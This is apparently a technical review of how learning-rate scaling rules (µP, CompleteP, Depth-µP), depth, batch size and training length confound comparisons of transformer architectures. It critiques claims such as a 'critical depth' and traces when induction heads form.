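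The explanation is plausible, but the Adam calculation does not establish it, because these experiments used gradient descent with momentum. With plain gradient descent, the change in a layer's output after one step is proportional to the squared length of the input vector. If the vector's entries stay the same size as width increases, its squared length grows with width, so the narrow model makes smaller changes at the same learning rate. The theory in the paper assumes vectors of about unit length, which removes this effect. Whether SP caused the slowdown therefore depends on how the experiments initialized the embeddings.

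The claim that greater width speeds up the learning of this particular memory still holds. The tuned runs support it, and so does another measurement. Bietti and colleagues estimated the matrix after a single gradient step from zero and checked how many tokens it would classify correctly. Step size cannot affect this result, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the highest one in place. Accuracy still improved with width, as it did with more data. Interference between stored pairs could explain the effect of width, and Bietti and colleagues also suggest that larger dimensions make the optimization problem better conditioned, meaning that one step size suits more directions at once.

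The size of the gap at an untuned learning rate is not a reliable measure of the effect of width, and neither experiment shows that a narrow model is unable to form the circuit. Training the output matrix alone is a convex problem, so it has no misleading local minima, but training the whole circuit is not convex. A narrow model that is slow to learn the output matrix might also form the induction head later, because in a separate experiment the query and key matrices learned nothing useful until the output matrix had learned its associations. Bietti and colleagues did not test how width affects this full learning sequence.

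### The dispute over what maximal-update scaling achieves

Yang and colleagues argue that µP is the only scaling scheme of its kind that allows hyperparameter transfer across width. However, in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that all four parameterizations they tested could transfer settings if each type of layer had its own learning-rate rule. They trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. The best combination for Adam, which outperformed µP, was the standard parameterization (SP) with an embedding learning rate that was the same at every width and a rate proportional to $1/n$ for the hidden and output layers, where $n$ is the width.

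These learning-rate rules match those in the µP column of the table above, and the main remaining difference is SP's larger initial variance for the output weights. The result is evidence against the claim that µP is unique, but it supports the calculation that led to the $1/n$ rule. It does not support using one constant learning rate for every layer at every width.

Everett and colleagues also question the assumption of aligned changes. If updates and inputs were unrelated, the largest stable learning rate for the hidden layers under Adam would fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from width 256 to 1,024 would call for half the learning rate rather than a quarter. In many of their settings, the earlier theory would have excluded the rule that worked best. They also found that the constant in front of each layer's rule needs tuning, and that Adam's epsilon, a small number added to avoid dividing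 by zero, can distort the updates if it does not scale correctly with width.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the alignment during the training of LLaMA-style language models. They express the effect of an update in relative terms. For a layer with weights $W$ and outputs $Y$,

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \text{alignment ratio} \times \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

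The alignment ratio compares how strongly the update and the existing weights each line up with the layer's inputs. µP assumes this ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, or about 16 at width 256 and 32 at width 1,024. In the earlier example, a µP step changes a typical weight by 1.6 per cent in the narrow model and 0.8 per cent in the wide one. Multiplying these changes by 16 and 32 respectively gives a relative change in the output of about 26 per cent in both models, as intended.

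Kosson and colleagues found that the ratio depends on width at first but soon falls to about 1 in both narrow and wide models. After that, the wide model's smaller relative steps no longer correct for a difference in the ratio. In the example, the wide model's outputs would change half as fast as the narrow model's for the rest of training.

According to Kosson and colleagues' analysis, weight decay can remove this imbalance. At each step, PyTorch's version of AdamW shrinks every weight slightly by multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. Over a long run, this shrinking balances the growth from the updates, and the relative size of an update settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If µP divides $\eta$ by 4, the wide model's relative updates settle at half the size of the narrow model's when $\lambda$ stays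 the same, and at the same size when $\lambda$ rises fourfold. In their runs of 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well when $\lambda$ was raised to offset the cut in $\eta$, a rule known as independent weight decay, and poorly when $\lambda$ stayed the same. They conclude that µP's scaling acts mainly as a form of warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and that a stronger explicit warmup can largely replace it.

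Yang and colleagues advise keeping the weight decay coefficient constant as the width changes. In PyTorch's default AdamW, this is the rule that transferred poorly in the longer runs. Weight decay takes on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have its full effect, which is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1. The choice of rule will therefore hardly affect a toy model trained for 2,000 steps, but a longer run may lead to the wrong conclusion about width even though the researcher applied µP as published.

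At a much larger scale, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared µP with a simpler method. The team trained small models at several sizes and learning rates, fitted a formula for the best single rate, and used it to predict the rate for larger models. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For models with 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, the predicted single rate gave better results than settings transferred with µP. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 per cent on the MMLU knowledge test with the predicted rate and 42.2 per cent with µP. Separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers brought no noticeable gain.

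Zhou and colleagues' result weakens the case for µP as the best way to train large models, but it does not justify using the same learning rate across model sizes. With the amount of data fixed, their formula lowers the rate to about 54 per cent of its original value when the parameter count grows sixteenfold. Their models grew in both depth and width, so the formula gives no rule for width alone. They also did not test dense models, which use all parameters for every token.

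They also found a likely reason SP worked better for them than for Yang and colleagues. Their models normalize queries and keys before computing attention scores, a step called QK-Norm, and the scores did not blow up as the width increased. When they left this step out of the calculation, the scores blew up again. A small change to the attention design can therefore change how much SP harms a comparison of widths.

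### Why different mechanisms still need separate tuning

µP is sometimes a tempting answer to the problem of comparing attention mechanisms, because it promises learning rates that no longer depend on the model. It only removes the dependence on width. Yang and colleagues define a parameterization as a rule for how settings change when the width changes, and the rule leaves open what the settings should be at any particular width. At the width where tuning begins, an SP model and a µP model can be identical. A second attention mechanism has its own best rate at that width, which µP does not supply.

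An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that mechanisms A and B are equally good when tuned, and that at width 256 the best learning rate is 0.001 for A and 0.004 for B. Both optima fall in proportion to $1/n$, and as in the earlier example of tuning regret, each model loses 0.02 nats times the squared number of doublings from its best rate. For simplicity, one learning rate stands for the whole model. A researcher tunes A at width 256 and uses its settings for both mechanisms:

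| Scaling | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| SP, 0.001 at both widths | B worse by 0.08 | B better by 0.08 |
| µP, 0.001 falling to 0.00025 | B worse by 0.08 | B worse by 0.08 |

Under standard parametrization (SP), the ranking of mechanisms A and B reverses as width increases, and the researcher might report that B needs a wide model to work. Under maximal-update parametrization (µP), B's false disadvantage appears at both widths and looks like a finding that holds across scale, because µP transfers B's bad tuning just as accurately as A's good tuning. Agreement between widths is therefore no evidence that the comparison is fair.

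The best available counterexample comes from Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*. They trained seven designs built from transformer blocks, Mamba blocks and combinations of the two. Under SP, the best learning rate depended on both the width and the design:

| Design | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
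| Mamba only | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Mamba alternating with combined blocks | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The search for the Mamba-only model did not go below 0.003, so its true optimum at the two larger widths may be lower. Even so, the transformer and Mamba already differed by about a factor of three at width 256. Under µP, all seven designs did best at the same nominal rate of 1.0 at every width. (The number looks large because µP divides it by the width, which gives the hidden layers a rate of about 0.004 at width 256 and 0.001 at 1,024.)

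In this case µP seemed to align the best learning rates across mechanisms as well as widths, but the evidence for a common optimum is limited. Neighbouring learning rates in the search were about a factor of three apart, the runs lasted 2,000 steps, and each used one random seed. In a finer search, the loss changed little between 0.5 and 1.5, so the designs could have somewhat different optima within that range. When Seo and colleagues judged these short runs by validation loss instead of training loss, the preferred rate fell from 1.0 to 0.1.

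Theory did not predict the common optimum either. Mamba's operations fall outside the conditions under which Yang and colleagues derived µP, and rules that other researchers had derived for state-space models transferred less well in these experiments. All the schemes also failed the coordinate check, a standard test of a µP implementation that measures whether activations grow or shrink with width over the first few training steps. Neither the derivation nor this check can replace searching for a new attention mechanism's best learning rate at the starting width, then running a smaller search at a larger width to see whether that rate has moved.

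## Comparing depths: residual scaling and the dispute over depth transfer

Maximal-update parameterization (µP) has rules for changing a model's width but not for adding layers. A researcher who tunes a two-layer model and copies its settings to a 16-layer model of the same width is therefore making a fixed-setting comparison, even if she applies µP correctly. Several groups have proposed rules for depth, but they disagree about which one lets the best settings carry over from shallow models to deep ones, and one group doubts that any such rule can do so reliably for transformers.

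### How residual blocks add up

The final residual stream contains one term for each block. The proposed rules multiply each block's output by a factor that shrinks as the number of layers $L$ grows:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream that enters block $\ell$, $F_\ell$ is the computation the block performs, and $L^{-\alpha}$ is the branch multiplier. An ordinary transformer has $\alpha = 0$, which makes the multiplier 1. The two main proposals are $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 1$. (The formula treats a layer as one block, although the attention part and the feed-forward part are separate blocks.)

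The sum behaves like the one in the width calculation. Before training, the blocks' outputs point in unrelated directions, so $L$ outputs of size about 1 add up to about $\sqrt{L}$. The changes that training makes line up across blocks, because every block moves in a direction that lowers the same loss, and their sum grows with $L$. With Adam, one step changes each block's output by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, so after the multiplier

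$$\text{initial sum} \propto L^{1/2-\alpha}, \qquad \text{change per step} \propto \eta\, L^{1-\alpha}$$

To keep the change per step constant, the learning rate of the blocks has to be proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$. Going from 2 layers to 32 has these effects:

| $\alpha$ | Initial sum, 2 layers | Initial sum, 32 layers | Change per step at a constant learning rate | Learning rate that compensates |
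|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 16 times larger | divide by 16 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 4 times larger | divide by 4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.18 | the same | no change |

For a transformer, the first row overstates the mismatch. Most transformers normalize the stream before each block, so the effect of the change depends on its size relative to the stream. With $\alpha = 0$, the blocks' initial sum is four times larger at 32 layers, so the relative change grows about fourfold instead of sixteenfold. By this estimate, the best learning rate still falls with depth, but the calculation does not determine by how much.

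The branch multiplier $\alpha$ affects only how a model trains, not which functions it can compute, because a block can cancel $\alpha$ by making its last weight matrix larger. If a gap between two depths disappears when a researcher changes $\alpha$, the gap came from training, not from a limit on what either model could represent.

### Do the best settings transfer from shallow to deep models?

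Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, analyzed very deep networks under every combination of branch multiplier and update size. With $\alpha$ below 1/2, the residual stream blows up before training starts. If the updates shrink too slowly with depth, it blows up during training, and if they shrink too fast, a very deep network stops learning. The learning-rate rule above, $\eta \propto L^{\alpha-1}$, is exactly at the boundary between these last two failures and avoids both for any $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1.

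Within that range they prefer $\alpha = 1/2$, a scheme they call Depth-µP, because at larger values neighbouring layers end up with nearly the same output, losing what they call "feature diversity". They trained networks of thousands of blocks with Depth-µP and found that the best settings transferred across depth, but each block contained only one weight matrix.

A transformer's blocks contain several matrices that multiply one another. A feed-forward block applies two in sequence, and an attention head multiplies its query matrix by its key matrix. Consider a toy block that multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If training changes them by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the product changes by

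$$w_2 \Delta_1 + w_1 \Delta_2 + \Delta_1 \Delta_2$$

Suppose that both weights start at 1 and that one step changes each by 0.2 in a four-layer model. The last term is then 0.04, a tenth of the other two combined. In a 64-layer model, the rule for $\alpha = 1/2$ cuts each change to a quarter, or 0.05, and the last term falls to a fortieth of the others. As depth increases, the two weights act more and more as if they contributed separately. Yang and colleagues describe this as the downside of preserving diversity. They report that it makes networks with deeper blocks perform worse and shifts their best settings with depth, in simple networks and in a transformer trained on web text. They conclude that every rule in this family has a fundamental limitation for such blocks.

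*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same term. With $\alpha = 1$ the learning rate doesn't fall with depth, so in the toy example each change stays at 0.2 and the last term stays at a tenth of the others. They argue that a shallow model's best settings depend partly on this term, so those settings should carry over to a deep model only if the term keeps its relative size. Their scheme, CompleteP, combines $\alpha = 1$ with µP's width rules and adjustments to weight decay and Adam's epsilon.

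To test it, they trained transformers of width 256 with between 2 and 128 layers, each on 300 million tokens. With the ordinary sum and with $\alpha = 1/2$, the best learning rate and initial weight size shifted with depth. With $\alpha = 1$ neither shifted, and only this scheme consistently gave deeper models a lower loss at the settings tuned for two layers. In a second test, they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter with a well-chosen batch size and weight decay. The learning rate then mattered much less under every scheme, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses.

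The runs with $\alpha = 1/2$ also show that the learning rate can change the result of a depth comparison. At a rate of 0.0039, the best for two layers, deeper models did not consistently beat shallower ones. The models did not rank in order of depth, with the deepest best, until the rate reached 0.0156, four times higher. A researcher who used only the lower rate could have reported that extra layers bring no reliable benefit.

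Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that the best learning rate transferred across depth with both $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 1$, using three random seeds per setting. For the largest model, $\alpha = 1/2$ gave a slightly lower loss than $\alpha = 1$, which they suggest might reflect the benefit of feature diversity. Their models normalized queries and keys, but removing this normalization did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues had reported.

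They also found an error in CompleteP's published rule for Adam's epsilon in the embedding layer, and noticed that the public code used one epsilon for all weights, contrary to the paper's advice. Dey and colleagues have since corrected both. The error may not explain the disagreement, because the original experiments used an epsilon of $10^{-16}$, and Dey and colleagues observed that any sufficiently small value works in practice. The two groups also used different data, learning-rate schedules and ways of encoding position, any of which might explain the disagreement.

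In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) tested the normalized transformer, or nGPT, which rescales the residual stream to length 1 after every block and moves it only part of the way towards the block's output. The size of this move is trainable for each dimension and starts at 0.05. They trained models with 8 to 128 layers on about 21 billion tokens. The learning rate transferred fairly well across depth in the unmodified nGPT, although the deepest models were somewhat unstable. Making the starting size of the moves proportional to $1/L$, which is roughly equivalent to $\alpha = 1$, made deep models less sensitive to the learning rate.

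When they instead reduced the blocks' learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, as Depth-µP prescribes, transfer broke down. The best nominal rate rose strongly with depth, which suggests the reduction was unnecessary. They call this a likely artifact of the architecture and say that it neither confirms nor refutes the case against $\alpha = 1/2$ in ordinary transformers. Training can change the size of the moves, so the starting value does not fix the multiplier. In the unmodified nGPT, the average size of the moves at the end of training fell with depth at close to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so these models had in effect learned a branch multiplier.

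Shigida and colleagues regard transfer at $\alpha = 1$ as apparently uncontested and transfer at other values as unsettled. Hanin, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the CompleteP paper. This fairly describes the later experiments, although the theoretical objection in *Tensor Programs VI* applies to $\alpha = 1$ as well. It matters more for testing a circuit explanation that none of these groups defends the usual practice of adding layers to an ordinary transformer and keeping its learning rate. The nGPT result is an exception only because that architecture adjusts its own multipliers.

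How much this matters depends on the ratio between the depths. The calculation above changes the learning rate by at most a factor of 2 between 1 layer and 2, but could change it by as much as a factor of 16 between 2 layers and 32. Toy models also need little enough compute that a researcher can search for the best learning rate at each depth, which avoids the dispute.

### Which shapes look efficient

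A model with a fixed number of parameters can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Many designers keep the width at about 100 times the number of layers. Dey and colleagues trace this habit to an influential 2020 study of scaling, which trained its models under the standard parameterization (SP). In their view, the settings in such studies suited deep models less well than shallow ones, a disadvantage they call a "confounding variable". They make a similar criticism of a later study that divided the learning rate by $\sqrt{L}$ without a branch multiplier and concluded that shallower models are best.

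To see how much the parameterization matters, they trained seven to ten shapes at each of three sizes: 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. At the largest size, the best shape under both µP and CompleteP had 32 layers and a width of 1,984, but the two schemes differed in how much worse deeper shapes performed. The table compares the best shape with the deepest one at each size. The smaller models trained on 200 tokens per parameter and the largest on 20.

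| Size | Layers (best and deepest shape) | Scheme | Loss, best shape | Loss, deepest shape | Cost of depth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 and 63 | µP | 2.867 | 2.973 | 0.106 |
| 50 million | 16 and 63 | CompleteP | 2.859 | 2.950 | 0.091 |
| 300 million | 24 and 125 | µP | 2.451 | 2.537 | 0.086 |
| 300 million | 24 and 125 | CompleteP | 2.443 | 2.497 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 and 179 | µP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
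| 1.5 billion | 32 and 179 | CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, switching from µP to CompleteP removed almost half of the apparent penalty for extreme depth. Under µP, a model stayed within 1 per cent of the best loss as long as its width was at least 38.7 times its number of layers, while under CompleteP the minimum ratio was 11.8. A model with 94 layers and a width of 1,152 has a ratio of 12.3, so it counts as efficient under CompleteP but not under µP, even though the choice of scheme does not affect what the model can represent.

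Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate at two layers and used it at every depth, so their results for deep µP models include any regret from using a rate far from those models' own best. The experiment therefore does not measure how much depth hurts a well-tuned µP model. They report that CompleteP saves 11.8 per cent of computation at the best shape and 34.4 per cent at the deepest, but these savings are relative to µP without retuning. Some regret may remain under CompleteP too, if its settings do not transfer perfectly. The table still gives some reason to think that extreme depth itself hurts performance, because the deepest shape did worse at every size even under CompleteP, which was designed to help deep models.

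### A depth limit measured at one learning rate

Fahim and Karim (2026) make a much stronger claim in their preprint *The Depth Delusion*, arguing that every width has a critical depth beyond which extra layers raise the loss, even though they add parameters. They trained 30 transformers with between 2 and 80 layers, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. By their estimate, GPT-3 and other well-known models are about four to five times deeper than they should be.

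Their main evidence comes from models of width 512, each trained on 6.4 billion tokens:

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 | 3.945 |
| 4 | 64 | 3.793 |
| 8 | 77 | 3.543 |
| 12 | 90 | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102 | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127 | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153 | 3.441 |

The 24-layer model's loss was 0.033 nats higher than the 16-layer model's, despite having 25 per cent more parameters. At the largest scale, a model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 reached a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.298 for one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

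Fahim and Karim explain these results by what they call gradient starvation. The gradient reaches the early layers only after passing back through all the later ones, and they propose that it shrinks exponentially on the way:

$$\|\nabla_\ell\| \approx \|\nabla_D\|\, e^{-(D-\ell)/\tau}$$

Here $D$ is the number of layers, $\|\nabla_\ell\|$ is the size of the gradient at layer $\ell$, and $\tau$ is the number of layers over which the gradient shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size. In a model much deeper than $\tau$, the early layers would receive too weak a gradient to learn, and their parameters would be wasted. The evidence offered for this is a set of gradient measurements, taken at each layer after 1,000 training steps in models of several widths, in which $\tau$ grew with the width $W$ and was close to $2.06 \times W^{0.44}$.

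At width 512, this formula gives a $\tau$ of about 32 layers, roughly twice the critical depth of about 15 fitted to the losses. With that $\tau$, the gradient at the bottom of the 24-layer model would still be about half as large as at the top. At width 2,816, which is beyond the range in which gradients were measured, the formula gives about 68 layers, so even the 64-layer model would be within the limit.

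Adam poses another problem for the explanation, because it rescales updates so that a layer whose gradients are half as large still takes steps of about the same size. A weak gradient could do harm if random noise drowned it out, and Fahim and Karim define the critical depth in terms of signal and noise, but they report measuring the size of the gradient. Their derivation doesn't settle the matter, because it starts from an upper bound that grows with distance from the output, which cannot show that the gradient decays.

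A more basic problem is that the design is a fixed-setting comparison. Every model in the main comparisons trained with the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, and the same random seed. Sharing a seed does not remove random variation, because models of different shapes don't receive the same initial weights from it, although Fahim and Karim say that fixing the seed makes the differences purely an effect of depth and width.

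Their only search over learning rates is in the last appendix, and it covers only models with 16 layers, the depth that performed best at width 512. The losses were 3.11 at a rate of 0.0001, 3.05 at 0.0003 and 3.15 at 0.0006. The shared rate of 0.0003 was therefore the best of the three for 16 layers, and doubling it raised the loss by 0.10 nats, three times the difference in loss between the 16-layer and 24-layer models.

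These three losses allow a rough estimate of how much mistuning could contribute. A parabola through them, plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate, has its minimum at a rate of about 0.0002. If the curve has the same shape at 24 layers but the best rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ or $1/L$, the 24-layer model would have between 0.02 and 0.05 nats more regret than the 16-layer one, a range that includes the reported gap. The estimate is crude because it rests on three runs with twice the usual batch size and ignores any benefit from the extra layers, but it shows that a modest shift in the best rate could produce a gap as large as the reported one.

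The 32-layer model fits neither explanation well. Its loss was only 0.006 nats above the 16-layer model's, yet under either explanation it should do clearly worse than the 24-layer model. This is true of a simple shift in the best learning rate. It is also true of a critical depth at 15 layers, because in Fahim and Karim's proposed formula the penalty keeps rising linearly while the benefit of each additional parameter shrinks. They suggest that the larger number of parameters begins to compensate, but it is hard to see why this would happen from 24 to 32 layers but not from 16 to 24.

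Random variation between runs could explain the irregularity. Across all 30 models, their fitted formula is typically off by 0.113 nats, more than three times the 16-to-24-layer gap and about the same as the gap at 7 billion parameters. The standard errors they give for the large models, between 0.006 and 0.011, come from fluctuations near the end of a single run and do not measure how much the result would change with another seed.

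The same runs include a comparison that would support a limit on width. With two layers, the model of width 1,536 had 65 per cent more parameters than the model of width 1,024 but a slightly worse loss (3.558 against 3.542). Fahim and Karim write that there is "no 'width delusion'", but they base this on the 16-layer models. Noise or a shared learning rate that is too high for the wider model would explain the two-layer result, and the 24-layer result could have the same explanations.

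The larger models provide better evidence that the losses follow a real pattern. At about 1 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.847 with 12 layers to 2.821 with 24, then rose to 2.839, 2.897 and 2.978 with 48, 64 and 80. Five models at 3 billion parameters followed a similar curve, with the lowest loss at 40 layers. Noise is unlikely to produce two such smooth curves. However, the deeper models were also narrower, which kept the number of parameters about the same. The comparisons therefore test how best to divide parameters between depth and width, rather than whether adding layers to a model of a given width makes it worse. The main evidence for that claim is the small gap at width 512.

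Loss also rises much more steeply at the deep end than in the CompleteP experiments, which used the same dataset. The 80-layer model with about 1 billion parameters had a width of 1,024, or 12.8 times its number of layers, and its loss was 0.157 nats above the best in its group. With CompleteP, the penalty was below about 0.023 nats at almost the same ratio and a somewhat larger size. The two studies differ in many other settings, so the parameterization may not explain the whole difference. Because the penalty varies this much with the training setup, it is a poor basis for a general limit on depth.

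Fahim and Karim acknowledge several limits. They have not tested models above 7 billion parameters or data other than web text, and they fitted the constant in their formula rather than deriving it from theory. They also acknowledge that methods for stabilizing deep networks might raise the critical depth and make the problem less severe. They do not list the shared learning rate as a limit. Their practical rule, that depth should never exceed about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width, also conflicts with their own results. At width 2,432 the rule allows 19 layers, but their best model with 3 billion parameters has 40 layers at that width.

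Some details of the runs are also uncertain. The main text gives the 64-layer model 6.38 billion parameters and the 32-layer model 6.86 billion, but a later table lists 7.08 and 6.92 billion, which makes the deeper model the larger one. The paper's formula for counting parameters supports the first pair of figures. The description of the feed-forward activation function also changes between sections.

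There may be a critical depth at these widths, but an experiment that uses one learning rate for all depths cannot distinguish its effect from that of a poorly tuned learning rate. To separate the two, a researcher would have to search for the best learning rate at each depth. At width 512, she could train models with 16, 24 and 32 layers at five learning rates from 0.000075 to 0.0012, each double the last, with three seeds per combination. If the best rate for any depth fell at the edge of the range, she would extend the range. The runs would also have to be long enough that a deep model's slower start did not determine the result. With 6.4 billion tokens per run, all 45 runs together would take about 4 per cent of the computation used to train the 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters.

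If the 24-layer and 32-layer models still did worse than the 16-layer model with each at its own best learning rate, and the gap was larger than the variation between seeds, a mistuned learning rate could no longer explain it. She could then repeat the search with a branch multiplier of $1/L$. If the gap persisted, the case for a depth limit at that width would be much stronger. If it closed, the limit would come from the usual way of training deep transformers rather than from depth itself.

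## Training length, batch size and the moment a circuit forms

A researcher who has found the best learning rate for each architecture still has to decide how long to train. If one architecture starts slowly, or its circuit appears late, a short run makes it look incapable. Giving both models "the same amount of training" does not solve this problem, because the phrase has several meanings and the choice among them can change which model performs better.

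### Four meanings of equal training

An update is one step of the optimizer. If each update uses a batch of $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, then after $U$ updates the model has seen

$$N = U \times B \times C$$

tokens, which is its token budget. A common estimate of the compute is $6PN$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters.

Two models can therefore have equal updates, equal tokens or equal compute, and these coincide only if the models share a batch size, a context length and a parameter count. The researcher can also train each model to a plateau, where its loss stops improving. (Some studies instead fix the number of tokens per parameter, as Dey and colleagues did in their second depth test, which gives the larger model more tokens.)

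Suppose that a shallow and a deep model have these losses after $n$ hundred million tokens:

$$L_{\text{shallow}} = 3.40 + \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad L_{\text{deep}} = 3.20 + \frac{1.00}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The deep model starts worse but has a lower floor. It needs four times the compute per token and, to fit in memory, uses half the batch size. For simplicity, batch size affects only how many tokens it sees. The shallow model trains on 1.6 billion tokens, except in the last row:

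| Budget | Deep model's tokens | Shallow loss | Deep loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 1.6 billion | 3.55 | 3.45 | Deep better by 0.10 |
| Equal updates | 0.8 billion | 3.55 | 3.55 | Tie |
| Equal compute | 0.4 billion | 3.55 | 3.70 | Shallow better by 0.15 |
| Plateau | unlimited | 3.40 | 3.20 | Deep better by 0.20 |

All four results are correct, but they answer different questions. A comparison at equal compute suits someone deciding which model to pay for. A claim that an architecture *cannot* form a circuit is closest to the question in the last row, because a missing circuit might have formed with more training.

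When a circuit forms abruptly, a rule that ends training once the loss stops improving may end it just before the circuit forms. The score of the best induction head typically stays low, rises sharply and then levels off. On a synthetic task that depends on the circuit, the loss can be flat before the score rises as well as after.

### When induction heads appear

Aoyama and colleagues measured how training settings affect when induction heads form. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and computed the best head's prefix-matching score at each saved checkpoint. They fitted three straight segments to the curve of scores and took the first bend, where the score starts to rise, as the point of emergence.

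They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with a context of 1,024 tokens, and the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch of 16. Heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. They also trained models with 12 and 24 layers, and added six public models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. A regression on the 35 models in which heads emerged gave

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

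for the number of updates. Multiplying by $BC$ gives the number of tokens:

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 per cent, but each update uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by about 55 per cent. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the improvement is too small to halve the number of updates.

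With a context of 1,024 tokens, the constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000 and $C^{0.38}$ is about 13.9. For a batch of 16, $B^{0.63}$ is about 5.7, and the product is 46 million tokens. The last column below gives the average that Aoyama and colleagues measured over three random seeds, converted from what appear to be base-10 logarithms of the number of updates:

| Batch size | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens | Measured tokens |
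|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million | 53 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 170 million | 127 million |
| 512 | 780 | 407 million | 426 million |

If a researcher trains two models with identical architectures on 200 million tokens each, the model with a batch size of 16 develops induction heads in the first part of the run, and the model with a batch size of 512 finishes without them. If she instead gives each model 1,500 updates, the result reverses. The small-batch model has no induction heads after training on only 25 million tokens, while the large-batch model has them after training on 786 million.

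The behaviour can also appear later than the circuit. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate equation for accuracy on repeated random tokens, which predicts that accuracy starts to improve at about 150 million training tokens with a batch size of 16. A run that stopped at 100 million would have induction heads but little accuracy, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the heads do not support the behaviour. Accuracy counts only the model's top prediction, so it does not change when the correct token rises from last place to second. With a batch size of 512, the model seemed to have failed the task when judged by accuracy, but the average rank of the correct token had improved abruptly.

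A model whose heads form earlier is not necessarily better at the end of training. As the batch size grew, heads formed after fewer updates, but validation loss after a billion tokens was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes.

### When deeper models get smaller batches

Deeper models need more memory during training, and the easiest way to fit one on the same hardware is to shrink the batch. Suppose a researcher trains a 2-layer model with a batch of 128 and a 24-layer model with a batch of 16, each on 100 million tokens with a context of 1,024 tokens. The measurements above suggest that only the deeper model will have induction heads. She might report that two layers are too few to form them, even though the induction circuit needs only two.

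If she gave each model 2,000 updates, she would make the opposite mistake. The 2-layer model would train on 262 million tokens and form the heads, while the 24-layer model would train on only 33 million and not form them. Depth would then appear to prevent the circuit from forming.

Gradient accumulation avoids the problem. The deeper model processes eight groups of 16 sequences one after another, adds up their gradients, and makes a single update. Each update then uses 128 sequences, as in the shallow model. This takes extra time but little extra memory.

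If the batch sizes have to differ, the learning rate may need to differ too. Seo and colleagues searched for the best rate at batches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 sequences in models that mix attention with Mamba. For the design made entirely of blocks that run attention and Mamba in parallel, the best nominal rate rose from 0.5 at a batch of 8 to 1.5 at a batch of 64. Every run had 2,000 updates, so the runs with smaller batches also trained on fewer tokens, and the experiment does not separate the effect of batch size from that of token count. Changing the depth can also shift the best rate.

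Keeping the number of tokens per update constant does not fully control for a change in context length. With $BC$ fixed, the number of training tokens before the heads form is proportional to $C^{-0.25}$ in the fitted equation. A researcher who doubles the context and halves the batch should therefore expect the heads to form after about 16 per cent fewer tokens.

### How far to trust the equation

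Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates how well the equation predicts, because both numbers contain the factor $BC$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models. Even a poor prediction of the number of updates would correlate well with the observed number once both were multiplied by $BC$. Their cross-validation is more informative, since they fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. It explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance.

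The exponents also depend on which runs go into the fit. A refit on six combinations of batch and context with three seeds changed the batch exponent from −0.37 to −0.47. The curve flattens at large batches. Going from 128 to 512 sequences should cut the number of updates by 40 per cent, but the measured reduction was only about 16 per cent.

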